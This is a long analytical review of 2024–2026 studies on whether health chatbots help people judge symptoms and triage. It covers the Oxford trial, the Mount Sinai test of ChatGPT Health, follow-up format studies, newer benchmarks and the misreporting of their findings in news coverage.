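Bean and colleagues' statistical tests treat the 600 responses in each group as independent observations, although most participants gave two and all the responses concern only ten medical scenarios. The resulting intervals estimate how much the scores might vary with different people, but not how much they might vary with different illnesses, which could be considerably more.

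This does not favour either side, because the researchers drew scenarios at random for every group, but it limits how far the findings can be generalised, especially to rare diseases. A chatbot might be more helpful to someone with an unusual combination of symptoms, but that person might also have more trouble describing them. The German trial covered other complaints, including joint pain, gynaecological symptoms and lumps, and also found no benefit from ChatGPT, but it too excluded back-and-forth conversation.

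### What people would do without a chatbot

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, who has written a book about AI in healthcare, encourages patients to use chatbots. Care is hard to afford or get in the United States, and Wachter told Riddle that a chatbot's advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. Wachter also stressed that AI does not replace a doctor.

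The Oxford experiment did not test Wachter's claim. The control group could use the web and their other usual sources, so nobody had to manage with nothing, and no group relied on a relative's advice. The paper's results are therefore compatible with his view.

The German trial comes closer, because its participants first chose where to seek care without any help. Reading ChatGPT's advice did not then improve their decisions. This counts against Wachter's claim on triage, at least for the ChatGPT of early 2024. Kopka and colleagues did not ask whether participants understood their symptoms better afterwards, which a patient might value even if their decision stayed the same.

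"Nothing" is also a doubtful comparison. Almost anyone who can open ChatGPT can open a search engine just as easily, so for most people the alternative to a chatbot is the one the Oxford group chose. Wachter does have a point that a free health website cannot examine or treat anyone either. Showing that a search is slightly better than a chatbot does not solve the problem of someone who turned to a chatbot because they could not get an appointment.

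The comparison has also become less clear-cut since 2024, because search engines now often put an AI summary above their results. If the experiment were repeated, many people in the control group would be reading text from an LLM too. Researchers would have to either switch the summaries off, which would make the control group less realistic, or leave them on and compare one use of AI with another.

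Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who researches AI at Harvard Medical School, discourages people from using a chatbot to decide whether something is an emergency. He told Riddle that the time to use one is shortly before an appointment or after it. Patients who learn about their condition beforehand can spend the appointment making decisions with their doctor instead of going through a long series of questions.

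The Oxford results bear on Rodman's warning about emergencies. The control group was better than the chatbot users at naming the serious conditions that doctors had flagged, and chatbots did not significantly improve participants' choice of care. But the results don't show that chatbots worsen people's decisions in emergencies.

The experiment did not cover Rodman's positive advice. Each participant had to decide whether to seek care, whereas a patient with an appointment has already decided. A mistake is also less likely to do harm at that stage, because a doctor will soon hear about it. After the visit, the patient may have a diagnosis, a letter or a list of medicines to show the chatbot. That is closer to the tests in which the Oxford researchers gave the models complete information, where they named relevant conditions very reliably.

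Rodman added that there are "no downsides to better understanding your health". That is true if the understanding is correct, but the Oxford participants who used a chatbot named fewer relevant conditions than those who did not. Chris Whitty complained that a patient who arrives convinced of the wrong illness can use up part of a short appointment.

So far there is little direct evidence about this kind of use. *More than Decision Support* (2026) is a four-week diary study of 25 patients who had current health problems and expected several appointments in the coming month. They recorded how they used chatbots such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Doubao. The researchers excluded ten others whose entries were too brief or irrelevant. The participants were 25 years old on average, and all had used LLMs before. A diary study can show what patients ask before and after they see a doctor, but without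 a group that did not use chatbots, it cannot measure whether the appointments went better.

Rodman and the Oxford authors disagree less than the headlines suggested. Both think that LLMs work best when they organise information that someone already has, but Payne and colleagues' examples are tools for staff, while Rodman would give a similar tool to patients. To test Rodman's proposal, researchers would need to run a trial in which some patients use a chatbot to prepare for an appointment and others prepare as usual, then record what the patients understood, what they asked and what the doctor had to correct.

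## Spring 2026: tests of ChatGPT Health and the dispute over their method

On 23 February, two weeks after the Oxford paper appeared, *Nature Medicine* published a test of ChatGPT Health, a newer product that OpenAI had opened to a limited group in January. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported that the product under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of cases that people could safely have monitored at home. The researchers, from the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York, described their study as the first independent evaluation of the product, according to Healthcare Brew (2026).

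The researchers wrote every message and scored the chatbot's replies, with no patients or volunteers taking part. Unlike the Oxford experiment, the test therefore measured the product's advice and not what people did with it. The researchers used ChatGPT Health itself, through its website, between 9 and 11 January.

### Sixty scenarios, sixteen times each

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine. Each case had two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and blood tests, for a total of 60 scenarios. Three doctors among the authors independently used published guidelines to choose the right level of care from four options, and they agreed closely. They accepted only one answer in 30 scenarios and two neighbouring answers in the other 30, such as a suspected blood clot in the leg.

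The researchers entered each scenario 16 times. They varied whether the patient was Black or white, was a man or a woman, had trouble getting to care, and mentioned someone else's opinion of the symptoms. This produced 960 answers, each in a new conversation. They told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message, explain its view in up to 150 words, choose one of four letters and state its confidence as a percentage. If it would normally ask a question, it had to choose a letter anyway.

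The table covers the scenarios with a single accepted answer.

| Right level of care | Scenarios | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

Whenever ChatGPT Health misjudged an emergency, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It never sent a non-urgent case to the emergency department, and its mistakes on those cases were mostly advice to book an appointment. Across all four levels of urgency, it was right about 66% of the time. GPT-4o on its own had scored 64.7% in the Oxford study, but that study used different scenarios and five options, so the similar scores don't show that the newer product was no better.

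The four emergency scenarios covered only two illnesses: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. The 51.6% under-triage rate comes mostly from one fictional patient, a 36-year-old man who had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In the version with measurements, the chatbot described his raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, but then played this down, partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

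During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in all 128 answers. One referee wrote in the journal's *Peer Review File* that the product seemed to do better on all the emergencies combined than the researchers had first presented. The combined total is 33 misses in 192 answers, or 17%. Both 17% and the earlier 51.6% depend on which illnesses the researchers picked, so neither is a rate for emergencies in general. The same referee warned that 960 answers made the test look larger than it was, since most of the variations barely changed the advice.

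ChatGPT Health over-triaged 34.4% of the non-urgent cases when the message included measurements and 95.3% when it didn't. For a young man with a mild sore throat, it always recommended staying at home if he reported a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, but recommended seeing a doctor in 13 of 16 answers if he had no test result. Most people at home have no test results, so the higher rate better reflects their situation, although wanting to rule out strep can be a reasonable reason to see a doctor.

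ChatGPT Health's confidence scores averaged 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. After the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the scenarios, its confidence did not predict its accuracy. The scores therefore did not provide the guide to uncertainty that Chris Whitty had wanted from chatbots.

### Reassurance from a friend

Some of the added opinions were falsely reassuring, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, and others were falsely alarming. In the scenarios with two acceptable answers, ChatGPT Health departed from its baseline advice in 8 of 240 answers when no opinion was added and in 32 of 240 when one was. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), using a statistical model that accounts for repeated use of the same scenario.

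Futurism's *Grok, Am I Sick?* misreported this as a chatbot being "almost 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms" after a reassuring remark. The raw rate at which answers changed rose fourfold, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 answers that changed after a remark, 30 were still ones the doctors accepted. The misreading comes partly from the paper's abstract, which mentions only friends and relatives who minimised symptoms. The remarks had no significant effect in the scenarios with a single right answer, including the emergencies.

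The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, but the data were too sparse to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

A separate set of scenarios concerned suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health is meant to show a banner with a crisis line number, but it did so in only 4 of 14 scenarios. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only his suicidal thoughts, and in none when it also included normal blood results. The researchers thought this might be the most serious failure in the study. It is also less open to dispute than the triage results, because scorers only have to check whether the banner appeared, without interpreting the chatbot's advice.

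### OpenAI's reply and the referees' doubts

OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) gives the company's reasons more fully. OpenAI said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context, not to give one recommendation in reply to one message. It also said that only a limited number of people could use ChatGPT Health so far, which contradicts the paper's statement that the product had reached millions.

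The point about questions is a good one, since the Mount Sinai prompt didn't allow them. But in the reply Medical Economics reported, OpenAI explained why the test might be wrong and gave no results from real conversations to show that the product does better in use.

Referees had raised much the same problem before publication. One doubted that the prompts resembled what a patient would write, and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and then sorting its replies into the four levels. Another expected people in a true emergency to call an ambulance instead of consulting ChatGPT Health. The authors replied that some people would consult it anyway, and that making the chatbot choose from fixed letters made the scoring reproducible. They acknowledged the forced choice as a limitation but did not test any other wording. The journal's editors also asked for data on actual use, which the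 authors did not have.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that their test was, if anything, too easy. They cited the Oxford study as evidence that real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice, and concluded that ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better with incomplete messages than with clear ones. The Oxford results support that conclusion, but the ketoacidosis case suggests that giving the chatbot less information can make it more cautious. ChatGPT Health made five mistakes in the 16 answers to the version with blood results, some of which it treated as reassuring, and none in the 16 answers based on symptoms alone.

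### One patient in four formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Sydney tried to measure how much the prompt had affected the result. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia, so they gave the 60 Mount Sinai scenarios to six other models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They changed the format but kept the medical facts the same.

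One of the patients is a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes. He has been very thirsty all day, is urinating a lot, and has slight nausea and stomach discomfort. He isn't confused and can keep down small sips of water. The Mount Sinai doctors decided he should go to the emergency department. When the message included his blood results, all six models sent him there every time, whatever the format. Without the results, how often they sent him there depended heavily on the format.

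The original prompt sets out his details under headings and requires a letter as the answer. All 12 answers to it (two from each model) were the letter for the emergency department.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then rewrote the facts as a message a patient might send, ending with a question about whether he needed to be seen and how soon, and let the models answer in prose. The models typically replied that this looked like ketoacidosis. They told him to check his glucose and ketones (acids that build up without insulin) immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them.

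The researchers then used two LLMs to assign a letter to each reply, and told them to score only the main recommendation, not advice about what to do if things changed. One LLM counted 3 of the 12 replies as emergency advice, and the other counted 6. They scored the rest as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours".

In another format, the researchers kept the original wording but deleted the instructions about how to answer. The models again wrote prose, and the judges counted one and five of the six replies as emergency advice. Finally, the researchers sent the patient's message with an instruction to reply with only a single letter. All 12 replies were the letter for the emergency department.

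The table gives the totals for all the scenarios and for the four emergencies behind the Mount Sinai figure.

| Message | Form of answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 scenarios | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, answer instructions removed | Prose | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Prose | 78.7% | 50% |
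| Rewritten as a patient's message | One letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

In both formats that required a letter, the models under-triaged only the asthma attack without measurements. The 50% arose because the prose replies also lost marks on ketoacidosis without blood results and, in some cases, on asthma with measurements. According to Fraile Navarro and colleagues, all these lower-scoring replies recommended same-day care. The Mount Sinai scale has no level for "today", so the judges gave that advice the same letter as advice to wait until the day after tomorrow.

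These are very different instructions for a patient with ketoacidosis. A man who follows the prose advice and has no way to check his ketones will go straight to the emergency department, which is what the doctors wanted. But the advice only works if the patient reads to the end, takes the readings and acts on them. Nobody tested here whether patients follow conditional instructions reliably, and it would be unwise to assume they do, because many Oxford participants had failed to use a chatbot's correct suggestions.

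About 60% of all the prose replies made more urgent care conditional on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, and 37% included a direct question. The researchers never answered, so this test also covered only the start of a conversation. They think the most important experiment missing from this research, including their own, is one that gives scripted answers to the models' questions.

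#### How far this answers the Mount Sinai study

The first version of the Macquarie paper made a stronger claim in its title, that the format, "not model capability", drove the failures. The researchers had used 17 scenarios of their own. In an asthma case, three of five models chose emergency care in 0% to 24% of answers when they had to give a letter, but in 100% when they could write freely. With the original Mount Sinai scenarios the effect reversed, and patient-style messages with prose answers scored worst. The researchers withdrew the general claim that natural conversation fixes triage failures and added "only" to the title.

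This supports only part of OpenAI's objection. The format clearly changes the score, but a more natural format does not reliably improve it. The models wrote new answers for each format, so the design cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

The 17% is not directly comparable with ChatGPT Health's 51.6%, because the Macquarie group used only one of the 16 variants of each scenario, the one with no remark from a friend and no trouble getting to care. On those same four messages, ChatGPT Health had made one mistake, or 25%. The missing variants may matter. In a smaller test with ketoacidosis symptoms, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight variants that left out someone else's opinion but in only one of the eight that included it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16.

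Doctors also disagree about the asthma case. Medical Economics reported that Ramaswamy told NBC News anyone with medical training would send that patient to the emergency room. The doctor who checked the Macquarie results thought same-day care was appropriate for the version without measurements. Both had a stake, as authors, in the work they were judging. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies, so a panel of outside doctors could change the headline figure more than any new prompt. Results differed for other breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a later test of respiratory questions, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases.

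### Questions designed to provoke bad answers

In April, *BMJ Open* published an audit of chatbot answers on subjects where misinformation is common. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of the Lundquist Institute in California and colleagues had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly so, HealthDay (2026) reported.

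An answer counted as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The raters also looked for false balance, where an answer presents a settled question as open. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers designed their questions to "strain" the models towards misinformation or bad advice. For example, they asked how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, which presupposes that it has some. Open-ended questions drew 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers.

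Adversarial questioning is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, and people do ask questions with false assumptions. But the researchers acknowledged that not all real questions are adversarial and that their approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are. The 49.6% figure is weak evidence of how often chatbots mislead people who ask ordinary questions, and it doesn't measure triage.

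BMJ Group also reported that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. That would leave only 20 such answers for the other four chatbots combined, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the five did not differ significantly in quality. The 29 may include answers that were only somewhat problematic.

### From several studies to one verdict

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of LLMs, wrote in *Please don’t trust your chatbot for medical advice* that the Oxford study, the Mount Sinai test, the *BMJ Open* audit and a study in *JAMA Network Open* had reached "essentially the same conclusion", that chatbots cannot be trusted, especially when amateurs use them. The *JAMA Network Open* researchers gave 21 models 29 cases based on a medical reference book. The models did badly when they had to suggest possible illnesses from limited information, but did well once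 they had more information.

| Study | Systems tested | Who wrote the messages | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Three models, 2024 | Members of the public | People's own answers |
| Mount Sinai | ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | Researchers | Urgency of the advice |
| *BMJ Open* | Five chatbots, February 2025 | Researchers trying to provoke mistakes | Accuracy and completeness |
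| *JAMA Network Open* | 21 models, 2025 | Researchers | Reasoning about medical cases |

Marcus is right that the studies support one another on some points. They used different methods and found serious mistakes in systems from 2024 to early 2026, so a company can't dismiss them all by saying one study used an old model. The Oxford and Mount Sinai results also both suggest that the models themselves are weak at judging urgency.

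But only the Oxford study had a control group. The other three found that chatbots make mistakes but didn't test whether people would make fewer without them. Someone who searches the web for the benefits of raw milk can find bad advice there too. The problems the studies found may also need different fixes. A chatbot that asks better questions might have helped the Oxford participants, but it could still accept a false assumption about raw milk or underestimate an asthma attack that the patient has described fully.

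Marcus made several errors in combining the studies. He said they had appeared in four journals, although two were in *Nature Medicine*. He said nearly half of the answers in the *BMJ Open* study were highly problematic, when the share was a fifth. He also wrote that the Oxford study showed models doing better when trained physicians used them, but the Oxford group had tested the models alone, without physicians.

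The *eClinicalMedicine* editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) combined the results more cautiously, as separate examples of risk. However, it contrasted the Oxford models' 95% with their users' 35% and left out the control group, so readers could not tell how people managed without a chatbot. It also called the 95% "diagnostic accuracy", although a model needed to name only one of several relevant conditions. Healthcare Brew noted that the Oxford study had a different design, but wrote that its models had triaged users incorrectly most of the time, when it was the participants who had chosen wrongly.

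News reports made further mistakes with the Mount Sinai figures. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* had an accurate headline, but the article said that ChatGPT under-triaged more than half of the cases it received, when emergencies made up only 64 of the 960 answers. It also said that the chatbot had suggested staying at home or booking a routine appointment in some emergencies, although the advice was always to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Futurism reported that ChatGPT Health sent 64% of people who didn't need immediate care to the emergency room, but the chatbot sent none of them there.

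The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?*, a reprint from the Washington Post, called the *BMJ Open* and *JAMA Network Open* studies "real-world tests", although researchers had written all the questions and, in the audit, had tried to provoke mistakes. It also reported that one in five of the wrong answers in the audit was dangerous. The highly problematic answers were a fifth of all answers but about two in five of the problematic ones, so the newspaper made the result look better than it was.

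In response to the Mount Sinai study, John Mafi, a primary care doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told NBC News that a company should test a product like ChatGPT Health in a controlled trial before release, to make sure that the benefits outweigh the harms. The Mount Sinai study was not such a trial. Its senior author, Girish Nadkarni, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because many people struggle to get care, and that safety tests should show developers where to add protections.

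## Do newer chatbots help people more? Later trials and tests

The most direct way to find out whether the Oxford result still holds would be to repeat the experiment with a newer model. A search of PubMed and preprints up to early December 2026 found no randomised trial since 2025 that compared members of the public who used a recent model to judge symptoms with others who did so without a chatbot. In the later trials with members of the public, everyone talked to a chatbot, and the researchers compared one version with another. Most tests of the newest models had no human users.

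### Chatbots that interview the user

As a remedy, Andrew Bean proposed that chatbots ask follow-up questions. The largest test of this idea is *SymptomAI*, which Joseph Breda and colleagues at Google Research released in May 2026. They had 13,917 unpaid American participants describe their own symptoms to a chatbot in the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

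The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the chatbot. All five used the same model and differed only in their instructions. The last column of the table shows how often chance alone would produce a difference from the user-led version at least as large as the one observed.

| Version | Instructions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| User-led | Stay on health topics and list possible diagnoses | – |
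| Fixed questions | Ask a doctor's standard questions about the symptoms, in at most six turns | 0.003 |
| Flexible questions | Collect the same information, but choose the wording and skip what is irrelevant | below 0.001 |
| Own questions, running list | Choose what to ask, and update the list of diagnoses at every turn | 0.003 |
| Own questions, final list | Choose what to ask, and give the list only at the end | 0.022 |

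To score the chatbots, Breda and colleagues asked participants to report any diagnosis they had received from a doctor or other provider. Two weeks later, they reminded participants who had no diagnosis. Only 1,228 people, about 9%, gave a usable answer.

Three family doctors then reviewed 517 of these conversations. Two of them read each transcript with the chatbot's suggestions blanked out, and each listed five possible diagnoses without looking anything up. The third doctor ranked their lists and the chatbot's without knowing who had written which. This doctor saw the diagnosis the participant had reported only after ranking the lists, and then looked for it in each one. A list counted as correct if the diagnosis was anywhere among the five.

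The two chatbots that asked standard medical questions were correct in 77.5% of cases, and the two that chose their own questions were correct in 72.1%. That difference was not statistically significant, but all four did significantly better than the user-led version. Breda and colleagues give the average advantage as "27.57% higher accuracy" without saying whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase. The user-led chatbot was right about 47% of the time if they mean percentage points, or about 59% if they mean a relative increase.

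Either way, this is the best evidence so far that Bean's remedy works on the chatbot's side of the conversation. It also partly answers Ethan Goh's objection to invented cases, because these people described their own symptoms and could answer questions that no written scenario would cover. But the questions may not explain the whole gap. Some user-led conversations never produced a list of diagnoses, and for one analysis the researchers generated the missing lists from the transcripts. The other versions may have done better partly because they had clearer instructions about how to finish.

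Users also don't always answer a chatbot's questions. One participant opened with just "Fatigue". The chatbot asked how long it had lasted, whether it was constant, how severe it was and whether there were other symptoms. The participant replied "Headache", and the chatbot sent another list of questions about the headache. The participant didn't mention that the fatigue had lasted about a year until after that second list. This participant had reported a diagnosis of Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid, but the conversation contained too little information to support it. The chatbot might have got more information by asking one question at a time.

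#### Comparing the chatbot with doctors

The doctors ranked the chatbot's list first in more than half of the cases, compared with the third expected by chance. The chatbot's list was also more likely than a doctor's to contain the reported diagnosis (odds ratio 2.56). These results don't show that the chatbot was better than seeing a doctor, because the doctors in the study could not ask questions or examine anyone and had to rely on an interview conducted by the chatbot. Breda and colleagues acknowledge that doctors might have drawn out different information.

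The accuracy figures may also overstate how well the chatbot would do for people with a new, unexplained symptom. Everyone in this part of the study had a diagnosis to report, and some may have known it before they asked the chatbot. The researchers mention participants who had lived with a chronic illness for years and could describe its typical signs. But some participants may have misremembered what their doctor said, which would make the chatbot look less accurate than it was.

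Breda and colleagues also tested Gemini on 50 written cases designed to evaluate symptom checkers. It listed the right diagnosis in 91.5% of them, compared with 72.6% of the 1,228 Fitbit conversations. The gap is in the same direction as the Oxford result, but it doesn't precisely measure how much accuracy is lost in conversation, because the cases were different.

Another test is relevant to OpenAI's objection that the Oxford study used old models. The researchers gave the transcripts to later Gemini models and asked for new lists of diagnoses. The later models did only slightly better, which supports the Oxford authors' view that medical knowledge was not the main obstacle to identifying a condition. The test doesn't show whether a later model would have conducted a better interview, because the questions and answers were already fixed.

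#### What the users concluded

Breda and colleagues scored the chatbots' lists but did not measure which diagnosis participants believed after the conversation, or whether they chose the right place to seek care. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether any of the five versions was better than a web search.

This does not test whether people use a chatbot's correct suggestions, which many participants in the Oxford study left out of their answers. A list of five diagnoses might make the choice even harder.

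Breda and colleagues give this problem little weight when they attribute the Oxford study's fall in accuracy largely to users leaving out or misrepresenting information.

### Other trials with the public

Adam Rodman recommends using chatbots to prepare for appointments. A Google team that included Breda tested a chatbot for this use and released the results in October 2026. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations with 802 American adults who used the Google Health app between November 2025 and May 2026.

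All the chatbots used Gemini 2.5 Flash. One group got a plain chatbot instructed to answer health questions, avoid medical advice and keep a summary for the visit. The others got one of two guided versions, which differed mainly in the length of their replies. The guided chatbots asked about the visit and the person's history, explained what was likely to happen, and suggested questions for the doctor.

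After the conversation, 73.8% of the people who used a guided chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used a plain one. They were also more confident about what to ask (81.4% against 67.1%). Three primary care doctors, who did not know the study's design, judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of the guided sessions they reviewed and 50.6% of the plain ones.

So instructions matter here too, but people can feel prepared without being prepared, just as the Oxford participants' approval of GPT-4o did not mean it had helped them. Tan and colleagues received survey answers for only 460 of the 866 conversations. They also compared only two ways of using a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either is better than writing a few questions on paper.

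The participants' ratings had no significant correlation with the doctors'. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) found similarly weak agreement when clinicians and non-clinicians rated the same output from two emergency triage tools. A doctor's approval of a conversation is therefore a poor guide to what the patient thinks of it, and neither opinion shows what the patient will do next.

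A trial in China, published in January 2026, took the opposite approach and trained the users. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, recruited people in 11 provinces and analysed the results for 2,113 of them. All of them consulted a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the GPT-4o used in the Oxford study. Half first received short video lessons on topics such as starting a conversation, managing its length and ending it.

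Evaluators scored how well each conversation showed the person's awareness of their own health needs, without knowing which group it came from. The average score was 2.95 out of 5 for people who had seen the videos and 2.34 for those who had not. The gain was about twice as large for people aged 40 and over as for younger people, and smaller in rural areas than in cities. People who had seen the videos also had longer conversations.

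These results suggest that what the New York Times called "user error" comes partly from lack of practice, and that a few minutes of teaching can reduce it. But Li and colleagues scored what people expressed in the conversation, not whether they made a better decision afterwards. They had considered adding a group that received ordinary care, but there were too few doctors and many were reluctant to have their consultations recorded. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), published the same month by some of the same researchers, reports a randomised trial of a chatbot for patients moving from primary to specialist care. Those patients were already in contact with a doctor, unlike someone at home deciding whether to call one.

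### Newer models without human users

Tests on models alone are faster to run, so they cover much newer systems. Several recent tests try to imitate how patients reveal information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), for example, uses four scenarios in which the opening messages are incomplete and misspelled and make the problem sound harmless. Only later messages reveal the danger.

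#### CARE-Bench

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) is a larger test of whether chatbots ask for more information when they need it. Its 500 cases come from existing medical dialogues and consultations, each of which GPT-5.5 rewrote as up to three messages from a patient. Human reviewers checked the cases that the model flagged. After each message, the right response is one of four actions: ask for more information, recommend self-care or monitoring, recommend a non-urgent visit to a professional, or recommend urgent care.

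The researchers tested 11 models on 269 of these stages. Given only the patient's words, the models communicated the right action 33% to 52% of the time. Adding a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the range to 46% to 64%.

The models were weakest at requesting missing information. When the patient had not yet given enough, the models requested more in only 19.0% of cases, or 33.5% with the added instruction. Most often, they recommended a non-urgent visit instead. A person who accepts that advice may close the chat before mentioning the symptom that would have changed it.

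The models also erred in different directions. With the added instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in only 5 of the 51 stages that required it, but recommended seeing a professional in 70 of the 123 stages where that was not yet the right advice. The model listed as Gemini Pro rarely recommended unnecessary care, but failed to recommend professional care in 64% of the stages where it was needed. A single accuracy score would not show this difference, which matters to both overcrowded clinics and patients.

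OpenAI says its newer models ask follow-up questions about six times as often. On 20 May 2026, the researchers told ChatGPT-5.5 that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. The reply began with advice to sit or lie down, then gave a long list of reasons to call 911 and some common causes, and ended with four questions. A count of follow-up questions would include all four, even though someone who is dizzy might not read that far.

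The scores depend partly on how the researchers used GPT-5.5 to reduce such mixed replies to one action. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had already found that converting free text into a single triage level can change a model's score. In a check of 120 replies, one human reviewer agreed with GPT-5.5's choice 95% of the time and another 85%. The researchers also limited each reply to about 225 words, which may have cut off the main recommendation in some longer answers.

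Hua and colleagues separately scored the last stage of each case, when the patient had revealed everything. Without the added instruction, average accuracy was 59.2% at that stage, compared with 46.5% over all stages of the same cases. Newer models still do better with a complete description, as the Oxford models did, although the mix of correct actions also differs between the early and late stages.

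#### PatientAgentBench

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that can carry out tasks as well as talk. The researchers, who work at Amazon, connected ten models to a simulated health service that let the models book appointments, request repeat prescriptions and message a doctor. Each model talked to simulated patients in 1,200 scenarios, for up to 15 turns each.

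Two LLMs, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored the conversations. The triage score depended on whether the chatbot asked suitable questions before acting, interpreted the symptoms sensibly and recommended the right level of care. The pass rate ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. Chatbots often failed by carrying out a request, such as booking an appointment, without checking whether the patient needed more urgent help.

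The models differed most in triage, where the strongest recent ones did far better than the rest. But newer models were not always better. GPT-5.5 passed in 76% of conversations, while its predecessor, GPT-5.4, passed in 82%.

A pass requires only three points out of five, and a conversation with little to triage received four by default, so these percentages do not show how often the advice was correct. The two models that acted as judges also came first and second overall. The researchers hid the models' names from the judges, which reduces the risk of bias, but a model may still give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. As a check, licensed clinicians scored 75 of the conversations. Depending on the category, their average was within one point of the judges' in 79% to 93% of cases, which is a fairly loose standard on a five-point scale.

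#### Can simulated patients stand in for people?

The Oxford group's simulated patients did not predict well how real people would do. CARE-Bench does not solve this problem, because its patients' messages are fixed in advance, whatever the chatbot asks. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that their cases assume cooperative patients, whereas real ones may leave out details, answer indirectly or misunderstand advice.

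Vatanparvar and colleagues went further by giving their simulated patients personalities. About half are cooperative. Some are terse or anxious, some play down their symptoms, and some are confused, so they are vague and forget details. Clinicians rated the conversations 4.78 out of 5 for realism on average, although they noticed that the patients occasionally used clinical phrases such as "crisis level symptoms".

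That is an improvement on a single, generic patient, but a natural-looking conversation can still be a poor prediction of what people would do. Checking this would require testing whether the chatbots that do well with simulated patients also do well with real people given the same scenarios. The judges in PatientAgentBench also scored the chatbot's conduct rather than the patient's final decision, so a patient who ignored excellent advice would not lower the score.

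### Doctors who leave out good advice

Doctors, too, can fail to use a chatbot's good suggestions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) originally presented a test for models alone, and a revised version adds a randomised study with doctors. Ethan Goh and Adam Rodman are among the paper's senior authors.

The test has 100 cases modelled on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. For each case, the researchers listed possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, and three doctors rated how helpful or harmful each would be. The researchers then checked which actions a model recommended and which it missed.

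Following a model's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. This gives some support to Robert Wachter's view that a chatbot is better than nothing, but in each case a doctor had already identified the problem and written the question. The scoring was also strict, because actions that a model implied but did not state often counted as missing.

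In the randomised part, 101 American doctors each wrote treatment plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Their plans were better when they could use AI, but they often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, and their plans scored lower than those many of the models produced alone. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the model's own answers.

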